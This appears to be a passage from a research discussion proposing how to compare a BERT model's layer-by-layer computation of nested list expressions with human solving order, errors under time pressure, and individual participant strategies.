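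Response time can't be used the same way for BERT, which runs all 12 layers however easy the expression is. Researchers would need to find the layer where each inner result becomes available and use patching to check that later layers rely on it. They could then compare the order of these results with the order in which people look at the lists. The model trained on expressions of 20 to 50 tokens would suit this comparison better than the one in the attention analysis, because few people could solve a 200-token expression in their heads.

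Wrong answers would also help, but people make few of them on short expressions. Schneider and colleagues recorded too few errors on the harder type in their first experiment to analyse which kinds of expression caused them. Time pressure would produce more errors. If people and the model then gave the same wrong answer to the same expression more often than expected from their error rates alone, task difficulty would be hard to accept as the explanation.

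The comparison should also treat participants individually. If half of them stop when they see a 9 and the other half solve every list, a model that matched their average time would resemble neither group.
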